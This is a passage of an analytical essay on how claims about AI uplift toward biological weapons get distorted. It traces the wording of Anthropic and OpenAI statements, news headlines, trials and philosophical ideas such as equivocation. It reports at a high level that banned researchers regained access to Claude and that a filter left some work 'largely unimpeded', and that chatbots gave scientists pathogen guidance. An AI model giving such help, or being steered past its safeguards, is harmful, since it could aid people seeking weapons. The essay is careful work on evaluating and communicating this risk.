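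The summary leaves out deployment, so a model that helped only with production would fit it. It also leaves out the scale of the harm, so help making enough toxin to poison one person would fit too. The summary is stricter in one respect, because "obtain" covers help with buying or stealing a weapon and "synthesize" doesn't.

Part of this wording dates from June, when Anthropic wrote in its summary for Claude Mythos 5 that CB-1 capabilities were "around the synthesis of non-novel weapons", with "around" marking the description as rough. The September summary introduced the description with "meaning" instead, so it reads like a definition. It also replaced "treat" with "judge", which made the verdict firmer even though the danger it described was smaller. A journalist who quoted the September summary accurately would still have misstated the threshold.

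The summary adds that Anthropic holds "this judgment with some uncertainty", but the sentence before covers both CB-1 and CB-2, so it isn't clear which judgment is uncertain. Only the body of the card shows that Anthropic had doubts about both.

### Five research projects become weapons programs

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes activity it had found on its services since December 2025. Much of the report concerns hacking, surveillance and fraud. One part presents five cases of people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". One case involved a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The others involved bird flu, animal venoms, toxins, and the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

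"Could support" describes what the research might be used for. Anthropic notes that the same kinds of work can lead to vaccines and painkillers. It calls the people involved "working scientists" and adds, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It had also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science". It concludes that the five cases are evidence of sensitive research by state-linked scientists who evade its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats".

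The five cases show that trained researchers want to use Claude for sensitive work. None is about novices, so they provide little evidence about whether Claude could help an untrained person make a weapon. The help varied a lot. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that two of its weaker models had given mainly "clerical assistance" with analyzing data and planning studies. In the smallpox-family case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour.

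The meaning of "uplift" changes within Anthropic's document. In the part on hacking, Anthropic defines it as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". By that definition, the uplift in the bird flu case would be zero, because Anthropic describes no harm from it. Yet Anthropic calls the uplift there "limited", evidently meaning help with the work.

News organizations covered the biology cases within hours. The table follows one phrase through six texts.

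| Text | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Uses that "could support biological weapons development" | Original |
| ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) | Misuse that "could have supported biological weapons" | Very little |
| CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) | "Possible biological weapons development" | Research becomes weapons development, but the doubt remains |
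| Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* | "Attempts To Build Biological Weapons" | The scientists now have a known purpose |
| Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* | Researchers used the models "to develop biological weapons" | The attempt becomes an activity under way |
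| Elgan (2026), in *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* | "Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons" | Scientists become rogue actors, and research becomes production |

The biggest change is that the headlines drop the doubt about purpose. Anthropic didn't know whether anyone wanted a weapon, but "attempt to build" implies that somebody did. Leong wrote more carefully below the headline, describing the work as "potentially dangerous biological research". Elgan also referred to "attempts" and "potential bioweapons" further down. Most of the examples in the free part of Elgan's newsletter are missiles and drones, which Anthropic had covered separately as conventional weapons. Those cases involve people building weapons, so they make the headline about biology seem better supported than it is.

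Other outlets expressed the doubt in some parts of their articles and left it out of others. Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude*, omitted it from the headline but included it in the summary line, which says that people used the AI "to possibly begin developing new bio-weapons". Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes five case studies of models "being used to develop biological weapons" in its second paragraph, but doesn't quote Anthropic's statement that it does not assert any intent to harm until the last. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* says near the top that Anthropic doesn't know whether the researchers were trying to develop a deadly pathogen.

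An article can be less careful than its headline. McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity", but Anthropic had described most of them as ordinary science. If five were concerning, CNN's wording would make the number look seven times as large. The story also places Anthropic's line about hacking, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", among the biology cases. The quotation goes on to mention "cybersecurity skills", so an attentive reader could work out the subject, but the line alone sounds like a finding that novices can now carry out biological attacks.

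Readers can also merge two claims that appear next to each other. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* added "Iran-linked cases" to the end of its headline. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries involved in the biology cases, and the Iranian cases it describes involve other activities, such as surveillance. Nothing in the headline is false, but many readers would conclude that Iran had tried to develop biological weapons with Claude.

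Quoted experts can also strengthen a claim. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times story by Volz, reported that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate, but also called the cases "potential plots". The story then quoted Andrew Weber, a former US defense official who had reviewed Anthropic's report before publication, on "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Weber has relevant experience and may be right, but this was his own judgment. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told the same newspaper that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". A later article that cited "the Anthropic report" for Weber's phrase would attribute to Anthropic a claim the company had declined to make.

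The headlines also made Anthropic's response sound more effective than it was. "Blocked" and "shut down" suggest that the work stopped. In the chikungunya case, the operator of the service the scientists used regained access within days of the bans, and Claude later gave editorial help with the research. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic wrote that the work went "largely unimpeded" by its biology filter, which it had designed for a different danger. It said it banned those accounts because they came from regions where it doesn't offer its services.

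Anthropic is partly responsible, because it placed the cases under the heading of "biological misuse" in a document about "threat actors". Those words imply wrongdoing, and the disclaimer about intent comes later. But the disclaimer was in plain language, and several news organizations found it on the first day.

### OpenAI's novices lose their training

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models would probably reach the High level in biology. It used two descriptions of the people such models might help, and news outlets added more.

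| Text, June 2025 | Who gets the help |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's footnote, as quoted by BGR | "Novice actors with basic relevant training" |
| OpenAI's main text, as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* | "People with minimal expertise" |
| Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) | "Those without a background in biology" |
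| Fortune | "Individuals with little to no scientific expertise" |
| Fortune China (2025), English summary | "Individuals with no scientific background" |

The chemistry graduate from the earlier comparison of novices would fit OpenAI's footnote, at least for chemical weapons, and Axios's description, but not Fortune China's. Within five days, a warning about people with some relevant training had become a warning about people with no science background. That is a much stronger claim about the model, because a complete beginner needs far more help. The change began with OpenAI, which used a looser phrase in the main text than in the footnote.

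Fortune China also wrote that OpenAI expected some models to reach its "highest risk tier". High is the second-highest level, as Axios' later story *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) explained. The mistake is easy to make because the word "High" doesn't suggest that there is a level above it.

News reports have also changed "capability" to "risk". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, wrote in a post that models would reach "High" capability levels. Dataconomy reproduced the post but called the level a risk classification in its own text, and Fortune did much the same. Capability is what a model could do without safeguards, while risk also depends on the safeguards and on who has access. A highly capable model that nobody outside the company can use may pose little risk of this kind.

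Futurism opened its article by writing that OpenAI's models "may be capable of building brand-new bioweapons", which changed both the task and who was doing it. OpenAI had warned about models helping people build bioweapons, and Heidecke had told Axios that the company was "more worried about replicating things that experts already are very familiar with". The article later corrected its opening claim by reporting his clarification.

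The next month, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High, OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* reported this as a lack of direct evidence that the model "has enabled" severe harm, and then stated that "testing revealed it could assist non-experts in carrying out harmful actions". OpenAI was unsure whether the model could meaningfully help a novice, but the article presents the model's ability to help non-experts as established and expresses doubt only about whether it has already enabled severe harm.

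Smaller changes were more common. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) has a "might" in its first sentence that its headline omits. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described OpenAI as classifying the agent "as having" High capability, where OpenAI had written "treat". It also explained that this was a precaution. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* has an alarming headline but quotes OpenAI's caveat in full. An OpenAI researcher's remark in Fortune that "we can't say for sure" was clearer than OpenAI's official wording and gave journalists a short version of the caveat to use.

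### What the chatbots told the scientists

On April 29, 2026, the New York Times published Dance's investigation, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. Scientists had given the newspaper more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed obtaining, making or spreading dangerous agents. The article, which The Star reprinted as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), contains many qualifications. Most experts thought a major biological catastrophe unlikely. AI was "one of several" recent advances that experts believed had increased the risk. The companies replied that the chats lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm.

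The headline is accurate and includes the most important qualification, that the chatbots were talking to scientists, who know what to ask. One scientist judged that an 8,000-word response was "not entirely accurate" but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions. This is an expert's estimate. Nobody gave the text to a novice or compared it with search engine results.

Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026) summarized the investigation under the line "Chatbots Are Quietly Teaching How to Build Bioweapons". That line omits the scientists and doesn't identify who is being taught. Newser's text mentions the scientists but omits the article's statement that users would need real-world expertise to follow the instructions. It also attributes a view to "some AI CEOs" and supports it with a quotation from one, Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei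 had written that biology worried him most because of "its very large potential for destruction", but Newser's headline applies those words to an "AI front".

The scientists and the companies disagreed largely about whether anyone could act on the chatbots' answers. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic told the New York Times that there is "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what a person would need in order to act. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the answers as "actionable, detailed plans". Calling them "actionable" adopts the scientists' position without mentioning the dispute. The entry's summary is labeled "AI generated", and the OECD warns that the database doesn't represent its official views, but a researcher counting incidents could easily miss both the label and the warning.

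Retelling can also change incidental facts. The New York Times described the microbiologist David Relman as having "advised" the federal government on biological threats. StrategyPage's *NBC Weapons* (2026) describes an unnamed expert, plainly Relman, as having "directed" the government on them. The change makes him sound more authoritative and the warning more official.

Ynetnews shortened the story accurately. Its headline, *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, kept the word "scientists" and named the original source, and the companies' reply appeared directly underneath.

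### Testimony and its expiry date

In the best-known testimony on this subject, given to a US Senate subcommittee on July 25, 2023, Amodei described work with biosecurity experts on whether AI could supply knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks or through Google. Amodei said the models of the time could fill in some steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems expected in two to three years, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces unless developers and governments put suitable safeguards in place. Amodei said this could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

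The statement therefore contains a finding about 2023, a forecast for roughly mid-2025 to mid-2026, and a condition about safeguards. People tend to quote the end of the statement. One online guide to biosecurity quotes Amodei as saying that "[AI has the potential to] greatly widen the range of actors" capable of such an attack. The bracketed words are a fair substitute for "could", so the quotation keeps some doubt. But it omits the two-to-three-year timeframe, the safeguards, and the finding that existing models were unreliable, so a reader can't tell whether Amodei was describing current models or future ones.

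The missing date matters more now that the forecast period is over. Without it, people can't compare the forecast with what happened, and the quotation can be repeated every year as a new warning. In September 2026, Anthropic still wasn't sure whether its newest model could significantly help people with basic training, which is a lower bar than filling in every missing piece. This doesn't show that Amodei was wrong, because a substantial risk may not come about, and companies did add safeguards. But it is useful information about the forecast, and someone who saw only the undated quotation wouldn't think to look for it.

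Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% believed AI "meaningfully increases" the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years. The figure combines experts who think AI already increases the risk with those who expect it to soon. A witness who told a committee that 70% of experts think AI increases the risk would be including the second group without saying so.

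Officials also hear claims through demonstrations. In 2023, according to The Star's reprint, the geneticist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help with assembling a dangerous pathogen, put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and had a colleague take them to a White House meeting. This showed that an expert could get accurate instructions and obtain materials, but it couldn't show that a novice would have managed the same, that a search engine would have been less useful, or that anyone could have done the remaining work. People who later describe the demonstration need to include those limits, because a box of test tubes is more memorable than a table of results.

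The comparison can also become unclear in written policy arguments. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay that checks the evidence in a paper opposing the open release of powerful models, notes that the paper refers in one place to AI reducing the expertise that a weapon requires and in another to AI giving help beyond what the internet offers. A good textbook also reduces the expertise required, so only the second claim gives a reason to restrict AI in particular. A legislator's assistant who took one sentence from such a paper might choose either claim.

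### Reassuring claims lose their limits too

Sloppy retelling can also make AI sound less dangerous. Walsh (2024) thought that the two early studies by RAND and OpenAI, which found little or no benefit from AI, might have overstated their results. RAND had tested whether people could write a plan, and OpenAI had tested whether they could find information. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift in "biological threat creation accuracy", although nobody in the study created anything. The researchers' own conclusions had already left out these limits before any journalist was involved.

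The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is easy to misreport in the same way. It found no significant difference on the core tasks, but it was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate. The New York Times investigation seems to refer to this trial when it cites "a study backed by AI companies" among research that found chatbots help novices learn certain skills but are not "particularly helpful" for the range of tasks needed to make a virus from scratch. The claim about skills fairly describes the modest gains on individual steps, but the claim about making a virus treats a failure to detect a benefit as a finding that there is hardly any. A headline such as "AI doesn't help novices make viruses" would overstate the result further, by leaving out that the trial used mid-2025 models and recorded few successes.

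A reassurance about one group of users can also be reported as if it applied to everyone. In the September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could "meaningfully assist a sophisticated user" with dangerous biological research. Volz reported that the older models "were not yet able to meaningfully assist in conducting dangerous biological research". Without "a sophisticated user", this sounds as if the models could not have helped anybody. But Anthropic had given Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with only basic training. Volz's version makes those safeguards look unnecessary, but Anthropic's two statements are consistent, because a model can help a beginner without being useful to an expert.

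### How general is the pattern?

Research suggests that exaggeration in health news often begins in press releases. In a 2014 study in the *BMJ*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 resulting news stories. They found that 33% of the press releases contained stronger claims about cause and effect than the paper did, and 40% contained more direct advice to readers. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't.

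The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration. Some findings may be easier for both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. The study covered causal claims and health advice, and no comparable count exists for claims about AI and weapons. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's CB-1 summary and OpenAI's "minimal expertise", where each company loosened the wording before anyone reported it. It fits the September misuse report less well, because Anthropic stated its doubts clearly and some outlets dropped them anyway.

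Of the 11 headlines discussed here that announced the biology cases in that report, six kept a word such as "possible" or "could" and five did not. The six include headlines from CNN, CBS News, the New York Times and an Associated Press story on ABC News, which together probably reached far more people than the other five. The 11 aren't a random sample, so they don't show how often the press as a whole keeps such words.

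Journalists can reply that a headline has to be short and that the qualifications belong in the article. This is a good defense for most of what headlines leave out, because nobody can fit a baseline, a task, a description of the user, an amount of help, a number of casualties and a degree of confidence into a dozen words. Most of the articles did include Anthropic's uncertainty somewhere.

Lack of space is a weaker defense for dropping the hedge, which takes up very little room. The six headlines that kept it averaged about 12 words, and the five that lost it averaged about 11. The New York Times fit "possible efforts to build biological weapons" into a ten-word headline, while Barmann's headline, which had no hedge, ran to 14. Caution doesn't seem to reduce coverage much either. In a later randomized trial with British press offices, some of the same researchers found no sign that more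 careful press releases got less news coverage.

The word "possible" marks a claim as uncertain without specifying which part is in doubt. In "possible attempts to develop bioweapons", the doubt could be about whether anything happened, whether the people involved wanted a weapon, or whether they could have made one. Anthropic was sure that the research had taken place but unsure what it was for. "Scientists used Claude for research that could aid weapons" is nine words long and limits the doubt to the purpose of the research.

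## How do shifting meanings hide agreement and disagreement?

When a claim about AI and biological weapons loses its details, readers may fill them in differently. Two people can then argue about the claim even though they agree on the facts, or both endorse it even though they expect very different things. Philosophers have described several forms of this problem, of which equivocation, verbal disputes and the "motte and bailey" fit this debate best.

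### Three ideas from philosophy

Equivocation is a change in what a word means partway through an argument. Palomar College's *Equivocation*, a teaching page on fallacies, explains that it mimics good reasoning, because the argument would work if the word kept a single meaning. Here is an invented example:

1. A trial found that AI gives novices uplift.
2. If AI gives novices uplift, more people can carry out biological attacks.
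3. Therefore, more people can carry out biological attacks.

If the trial measured test scores, "uplift" in line 1 means better answers. But line 2 is obviously true only if "uplift" means a greater ability to carry out an attack. A reassuring argument has the same flaw if it starts from a trial that found no uplift in completing laboratory tasks and concludes that AI gives attackers no uplift of any kind, including in planning.

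Stoneham argues in *On equivocation* (2003) that people who equivocate make an epistemological error, not a logical one. That seems right for this example. If "uplift" means better answers throughout, the argument is valid, but nobody knows whether line 2 is true. If it means a greater ability to attack, nobody knows whether line 1 is true, because the trial didn't measure that.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when people disagree about a sentence only because they disagree about what one of its words means. In his main example, which comes from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. The argument ends once they separate two meanings of "go round". The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to its north,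 east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it.

Chalmers proposes testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides can still state something they disagree about. People who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree about everything else once they stop using "planet". Often part of the disagreement survives, which means the dispute was only partly verbal. The test can fail for very basic concepts that no other words express, but "uplift" can be expressed in other words.

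People can also seem to agree because they use the same words with different meanings. An essay on the website Read the Sequences suggests banning the term "artificial intelligence" and asking people what they expect to see, which may reveal conflicting expectations that the shared term had hidden. Similarly, a company and a legislator might both say that a model gives novices meaningful assistance. The company may mean that the model scored above a certain mark on a written test, while the legislator may mean that a teenager could now make a weapon. They might not notice the difference until they had to agree on a law.

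Some verbal disputes are still worth having. In Chalmers's example, the meaning of a word can decide whether someone has broken the law. Whether a model "significantly" helps people is partly a question about what that word means, but the answer affects which safeguards the model needs under Anthropic's policy.

Someone using a motte and bailey defends a position by making a bold claim, retreating to a modest one when challenged, and returning to the bold one when the challenger has gone. Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named the tactic after a medieval castle with a strong but unpleasant tower, the motte, beside pleasant land that is hard to defend, the bailey. Here the bold claim might be that chatbots let anyone build a biological weapon, and the modest one that chatbots help untrained people answer biology questions.

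In a later post on the Practical Ethics blog, Shackel wrote that the term describes a body of claims, not a fallacy. The retreat need not involve an ambiguous word. The usual fallacy is to offer arguments for the modest claim as if they supported the bold one. Shackel added that one group can advance the bold claim while another defends the modest one, and that critics can fairly object if both groups hold the same doctrine.

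### The two February papers without the disputed words

The two trials published in February 2026 are a good case for Chalmers's test. People can cite the paper by Zhang and colleagues as proof that novices get a large uplift from AI, and the one by Hong and colleagues as proof that they get none. Without "uplift", "novice" and "significant", the main results are roughly these:

- People with little or no experience of complex biological experiments gave more correct answers to biology problems on a computer when they could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the web (about 17% against 5%).
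- Among people with at most two weeks' experience of certain kinds of laboratory work, about as many completed three set tasks in eight weeks with such models as without them (5% against 7%), though the trial was too small to exclude a sizable effect in either direction.

Both statements can be true because they concern different tasks, and neither paper denies this. Zhang and colleagues leave open what the effect would be in physical laboratories, and Hong and colleagues report a "modest performance benefit" rather than no benefit. The blog post *From Protocol to Pipette* also treats the studies as complementary.

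The apparent contradiction is only a difference in wording, but a real disagreement remains about how well results on a computer predict results in a laboratory, and how well either predicts an attack.

### From the computer to the laboratory

Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the laboratory trial, compares high scores on biology tests to memorizing a driver's manual, which doesn't show that someone can drive. Zhang and colleagues are more willing to draw practical conclusions, writing that people with limited experience can now perform tasks that once took years of training, such as designing experiments and troubleshooting protocols. But their participants did this only on a computer, so "perform" means much less here than many readers would assume.

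A later analysis makes the laboratory result harder to interpret. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The analysis focused on assembling DNA, the only one of the five tasks at which the AI group did slightly worse. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

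Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used an unsuitable method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did. Based on the original count, the success rate for the hands-on part would have been 12 in 56, or 21%.

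Bad advice from the models misled some people before the hands-on work began, so poor hand skills were not the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they suggest that a new trial could find a larger benefit.

If all 60 people had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the group without AI. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable approach may also have been better at laboratory work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

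The analysis also weakens a common explanation for the two February results, that AI helps with thinking but not with physical work. In the laboratory trial, AI often failed to help with a thinking task. Yet the largest gain Zhang and colleagues measured was on a coding task about DNA fragments, where the average score rose from 17% to 78%. The tasks differed, and the participants in the coding study could program. Even so, the contrast suggests that a high score on one computer task may not carry over to another, let alone to a laboratory.

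Researchers could test whether gains in written answers predict gains in laboratory work by giving several models to different groups of untrained people and measuring both. If the models that most improved the answers also most improved the laboratory results, companies could put more trust in written tests. Neither February trial was designed to make this comparison, because each measured only one kind of outcome.

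*From Protocol to Pipette* points out that a novice could use AI to design an experiment and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's manual skills would then hardly matter, though the people running the laboratory might notice something wrong and refuse. Neither trial covered this arrangement, and the post calls for a study of it.

### Is inexperience in the laboratory a strong barrier?

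*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an October 2026 essay by SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that people use "tacit knowledge" for anything from handling a pipette to the expert judgment needed to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. It estimates that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole protocol in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose new kinds of failure takes years.

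Jia and colleagues say the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. If so, the years it takes to become an expert offer little protection. Jia and colleagues note that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition in engineering living systems, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

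These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of those people had teachers, equipment and plenty of time, so the figures are weaker evidence about someone learning alone. The trial by Hong and colleagues is closer to that situation and gives each side some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it. However, very few in either group completed all three core tasks.

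Peppin and colleagues are more skeptical in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024). They argue that researchers had not explained in enough detail how better access to information would lead to an attack, and that the studies were few, small and often unclear about their methods. They ask researchers to analyze the whole chain from intention to release, and quote the maxim that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". They conclude that harm from AI is "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible.

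Much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers arises because they ask different questions. Peppin and colleagues ask whether the AI models of 2024 increased the danger. Jia and colleagues ask whether inexperience stops people, with or without AI, and leave AI's effect to a later essay. Both could be right. If laboratory skills were easy to learn and chatbots were no more helpful than a search engine, inexperience would be a weak barrier and AI would still give no uplift.

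Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials to make and release a harmful agent. Jia and colleagues write that hundreds of thousands of people routinely do laboratory work. These numbers don't conflict, because they count different groups, and most people who work in laboratories may not be able to make a weapon.

The term "tacit knowledge" causes more confusion. Chalmers suggests replacing a disputed word with numbered versions, one for each definition. Tacit knowledge 1 could be basic hand skills, and tacit knowledge 2 could be expert judgment. Jia and colleagues agree that expert judgment is a real barrier. Peppin and colleagues stress tacit knowledge mainly when they discuss developing pathogens with particular properties, where expert judgment matters most, so the two papers barely disagree on that point.

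Other writers do disagree with Jia and colleagues about basic skills. Abi Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, counts muscle memory and sense memory as tacit knowledge, and argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, not reading. Jia and colleagues think that many people could learn such skills from documents and practice. Numbering the term's meanings does not resolve this dispute. A trial could help settle it by comparing people who have a mentor with people who have only written and video instructions.

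The main factual dispute between Jia and colleagues and Peppin and colleagues is what the easiest dangerous route requires. Jia and colleagues say it requires only foundational skills, while Peppin and colleagues write of "formidable barriers", including a deep understanding of laboratory protocols. But in a table in their paper, Peppin and colleagues rate the barrier for some known pathogens as "medium". Experts can't easily resolve this in public, because a detailed argument that a route is easy would also help people follow it. Readers therefore have to rely more than usual on the judgment of people who have seen evidence they can't publish.

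A novice's chance of managing the laboratory work matters even to people who care only about AI. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of producing a workable plan from 20% to 80%, and the only other obstacle is the laboratory work. If the novice has a 1% chance of managing that work, the overall chance of success rises from 0.2% to 0.8%. If the novice has a 50% chance, it rises from 10% to 40%. The uplift is fourfold in both cases, but it adds 50 times as many successes per attempt in the second.

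Researchers also differ about how much caution to apply while the evidence is incomplete. They could accept every experimental result so far and still disagree about who has to prove what. Peppin and colleagues want precise threat models and better experiments to guide policy. Jia and colleagues warn against relying on attackers' inexperience for security. Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that governments and developers must either show that available models "do not meaningfully reduce the difficulty of dangerous biology" or add much stronger safeguards.

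### Can anyone prove these claims wrong?

Critics sometimes say that warnings about AI and biological weapons can't be proved wrong. If novices do badly in a trial, someone can reply that the next model will be better or that a determined attacker would do more. This criticism is right about only some readings of the warnings, and it also applies to several reassuring claims.

| Reading | Result that would count against it | Evidence so far |
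|---|---|---|
| Untrained people answer biology questions better with a given model than with search | No gain in a large enough trial | Zhang and colleagues found a gain on seven of eight sets of tasks |
| Newer models help untrained people more in the laboratory than those of mid-2025 did | No larger gain when researchers repeat the trial with newer models | Rodriguez and colleagues found better advice from newer models, but did not run a new trial |
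| Inexperience stops most people from doing the laboratory work | Most beginners complete it within a few months | In the trial by Hong and colleagues, most grew cells but few completed all three core tasks |
| AI "could" help somebody make a weapon | None in practice | One success would prove it, but no number of failures would disprove it |
| AI gives no "meaningful" help | None until someone says how much help is meaningful | People can dismiss any gain as too small |
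| A company "cannot rule out" that its model helps novices | A result, named in advance, that would rule it out | Anthropic once set such a mark for a written test |
| AI raises the yearly chance of an attack | In principle, a very long record of attacks | Too few attacks to tell |

The first three readings are ordinary scientific claims that could each turn out to be false. For example, the experts who forecast the results of the laboratory trial expected a percentage-point gain that didn't appear.

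The claim by Rodriguez and colleagues about newer models responds to a disappointing result but can still be tested. They identified a particular mistake, checked whether newer models still made it, and suggested what a future trial might find, whereas repeating "the models were too old" after every trial would be an empty excuse. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 18% to 32% on the DNA task, a new trial would need about 150 people per group, roughly twice as many as the first had. A null result from a trial of that size would count strongly against a benefit as large as the rough calculation suggests.

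Claims about the yearly chance of an attack are harder to test, because attacks are rare. Suppose AI doubled the chance of a major attack from 1% to 2% a year. The chance of ten years without an attack would fall only from about 90% to 82%. Ten years without an attack would therefore be very weak evidence about whether AI had doubled the chance, and so would a single attack. But such a claim usually depends on others that researchers can test, such as the claim that AI helps people through particular stages. If those proved false, the claim about attacks would lose most of its support.

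A claim can be worth acting on even if nobody can test it directly. Governments prepare for rare disasters before enough of them have happened to measure how often they occur. But if a speaker cites a trial as support and would have given the same warning or reassurance whatever the result, the speaker isn't relying on the trial.

### Alarm, reassurance and intent

The same loose wording can make AI sound more or less dangerous. Scale AI, the company that ran the computer study with SecureBio and university researchers, opens its summary by saying that AI can "in some cases" approximate years of biology study in hours. It later notes that people would still have to turn knowledge into action in the real world. A reader who stops after the first line could easily mistake higher scores for the ability to work as a biologist.

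Peppin and colleagues make a similar jump in the reassuring direction. The studies they reviewed had mostly found no statistically significant uplift in people's plans or access to information, so they conclude that the language models of the time did not "meaningfully increase the risk" of someone planning and conducting an attack. They treat a lack of significance as a lack of effect, and plans as a stand-in for attacks. In a table caption, they write that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk, but the table lists the significance of one company's result as unclear.

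A campaigner and a skeptic could each cite the same study to support their view. Sundaram, for example, cites RAND's 2024 exercise as research in which language models did about as well as an internet search, and later in the same article as a sign that AI "could erode traditional barriers of tacit knowledge". The two statements are compatible, because the first is about the results and the second is about what might follow as biotechnology becomes more automated.

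These examples are evidence that meanings shift, but not that anyone shifts them on purpose. Shackel's diagnosis requires someone to make a bold claim, retreat under criticism and then return to the bold claim. A document that contains both a bold sentence and a cautious one doesn't show that pattern, because its summary and its discussion of limits may just have had different purposes. Better evidence would be a speaker who accepts a correction and then repeats the original claim to another audience, or internal messages about choosing an ambiguous word. None of the examples here includes either.

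*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports that fields define "uplift" differently. People can therefore mislead each other without intending to, even when each uses the word correctly by their own standards. Chalmers notes that speakers can also be wrong about what their own words mean, or defer to how others use them.

Both papers report results that weaken their own headline findings, although each study involved an organization that might have favored those findings. People can cite the laboratory trial as reassurance, but Hong and colleagues also describe signs of a benefit from AI. The computer study is more alarming, but Zhang and colleagues also report a task on which AI didn't help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies founded, helped pay for the laboratory trial, though Hong and colleagues state that the funders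 had no authority over its design. SecureBio, which works to prevent biological threats, contributed to the computer study.

Moving from a bold claim to a modest one is often the right response to a good objection, and the modest claim may be enough to justify a modest policy. For example, if AI helps beginners through the early steps of laboratory work, that could be a good reason for cheap filters even if few beginners complete the work. Shackel calls the diagnosis of a motte and bailey "invariably fatal" to a doctrine, which is too strong here.

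When someone retreats to a weaker claim, it is useful to check whether they also change the policy they based on the stronger one. Suppose someone demands a ban on a model because it lets anyone build a weapon, but when questioned defends only the finding that it improves test scores. They should no longer use the first claim to justify the ban. Similarly, someone who opposes all safeguards because AI gives novices no help needs another reason if they will defend only the claim that one trial of 2025 models found no significant effect.

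## Can the terms be given fixed meanings, and at what cost?

Loose wording can make people talk past each other, and an obvious remedy is to define the terms before anyone runs a test. Amazon's framework, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, is the most explicit attempt so far. They defined each part of the claim that a model gives non-experts uplift towards a weapon, and then ran a trial using those definitions.

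### Amazon's definitions and trial

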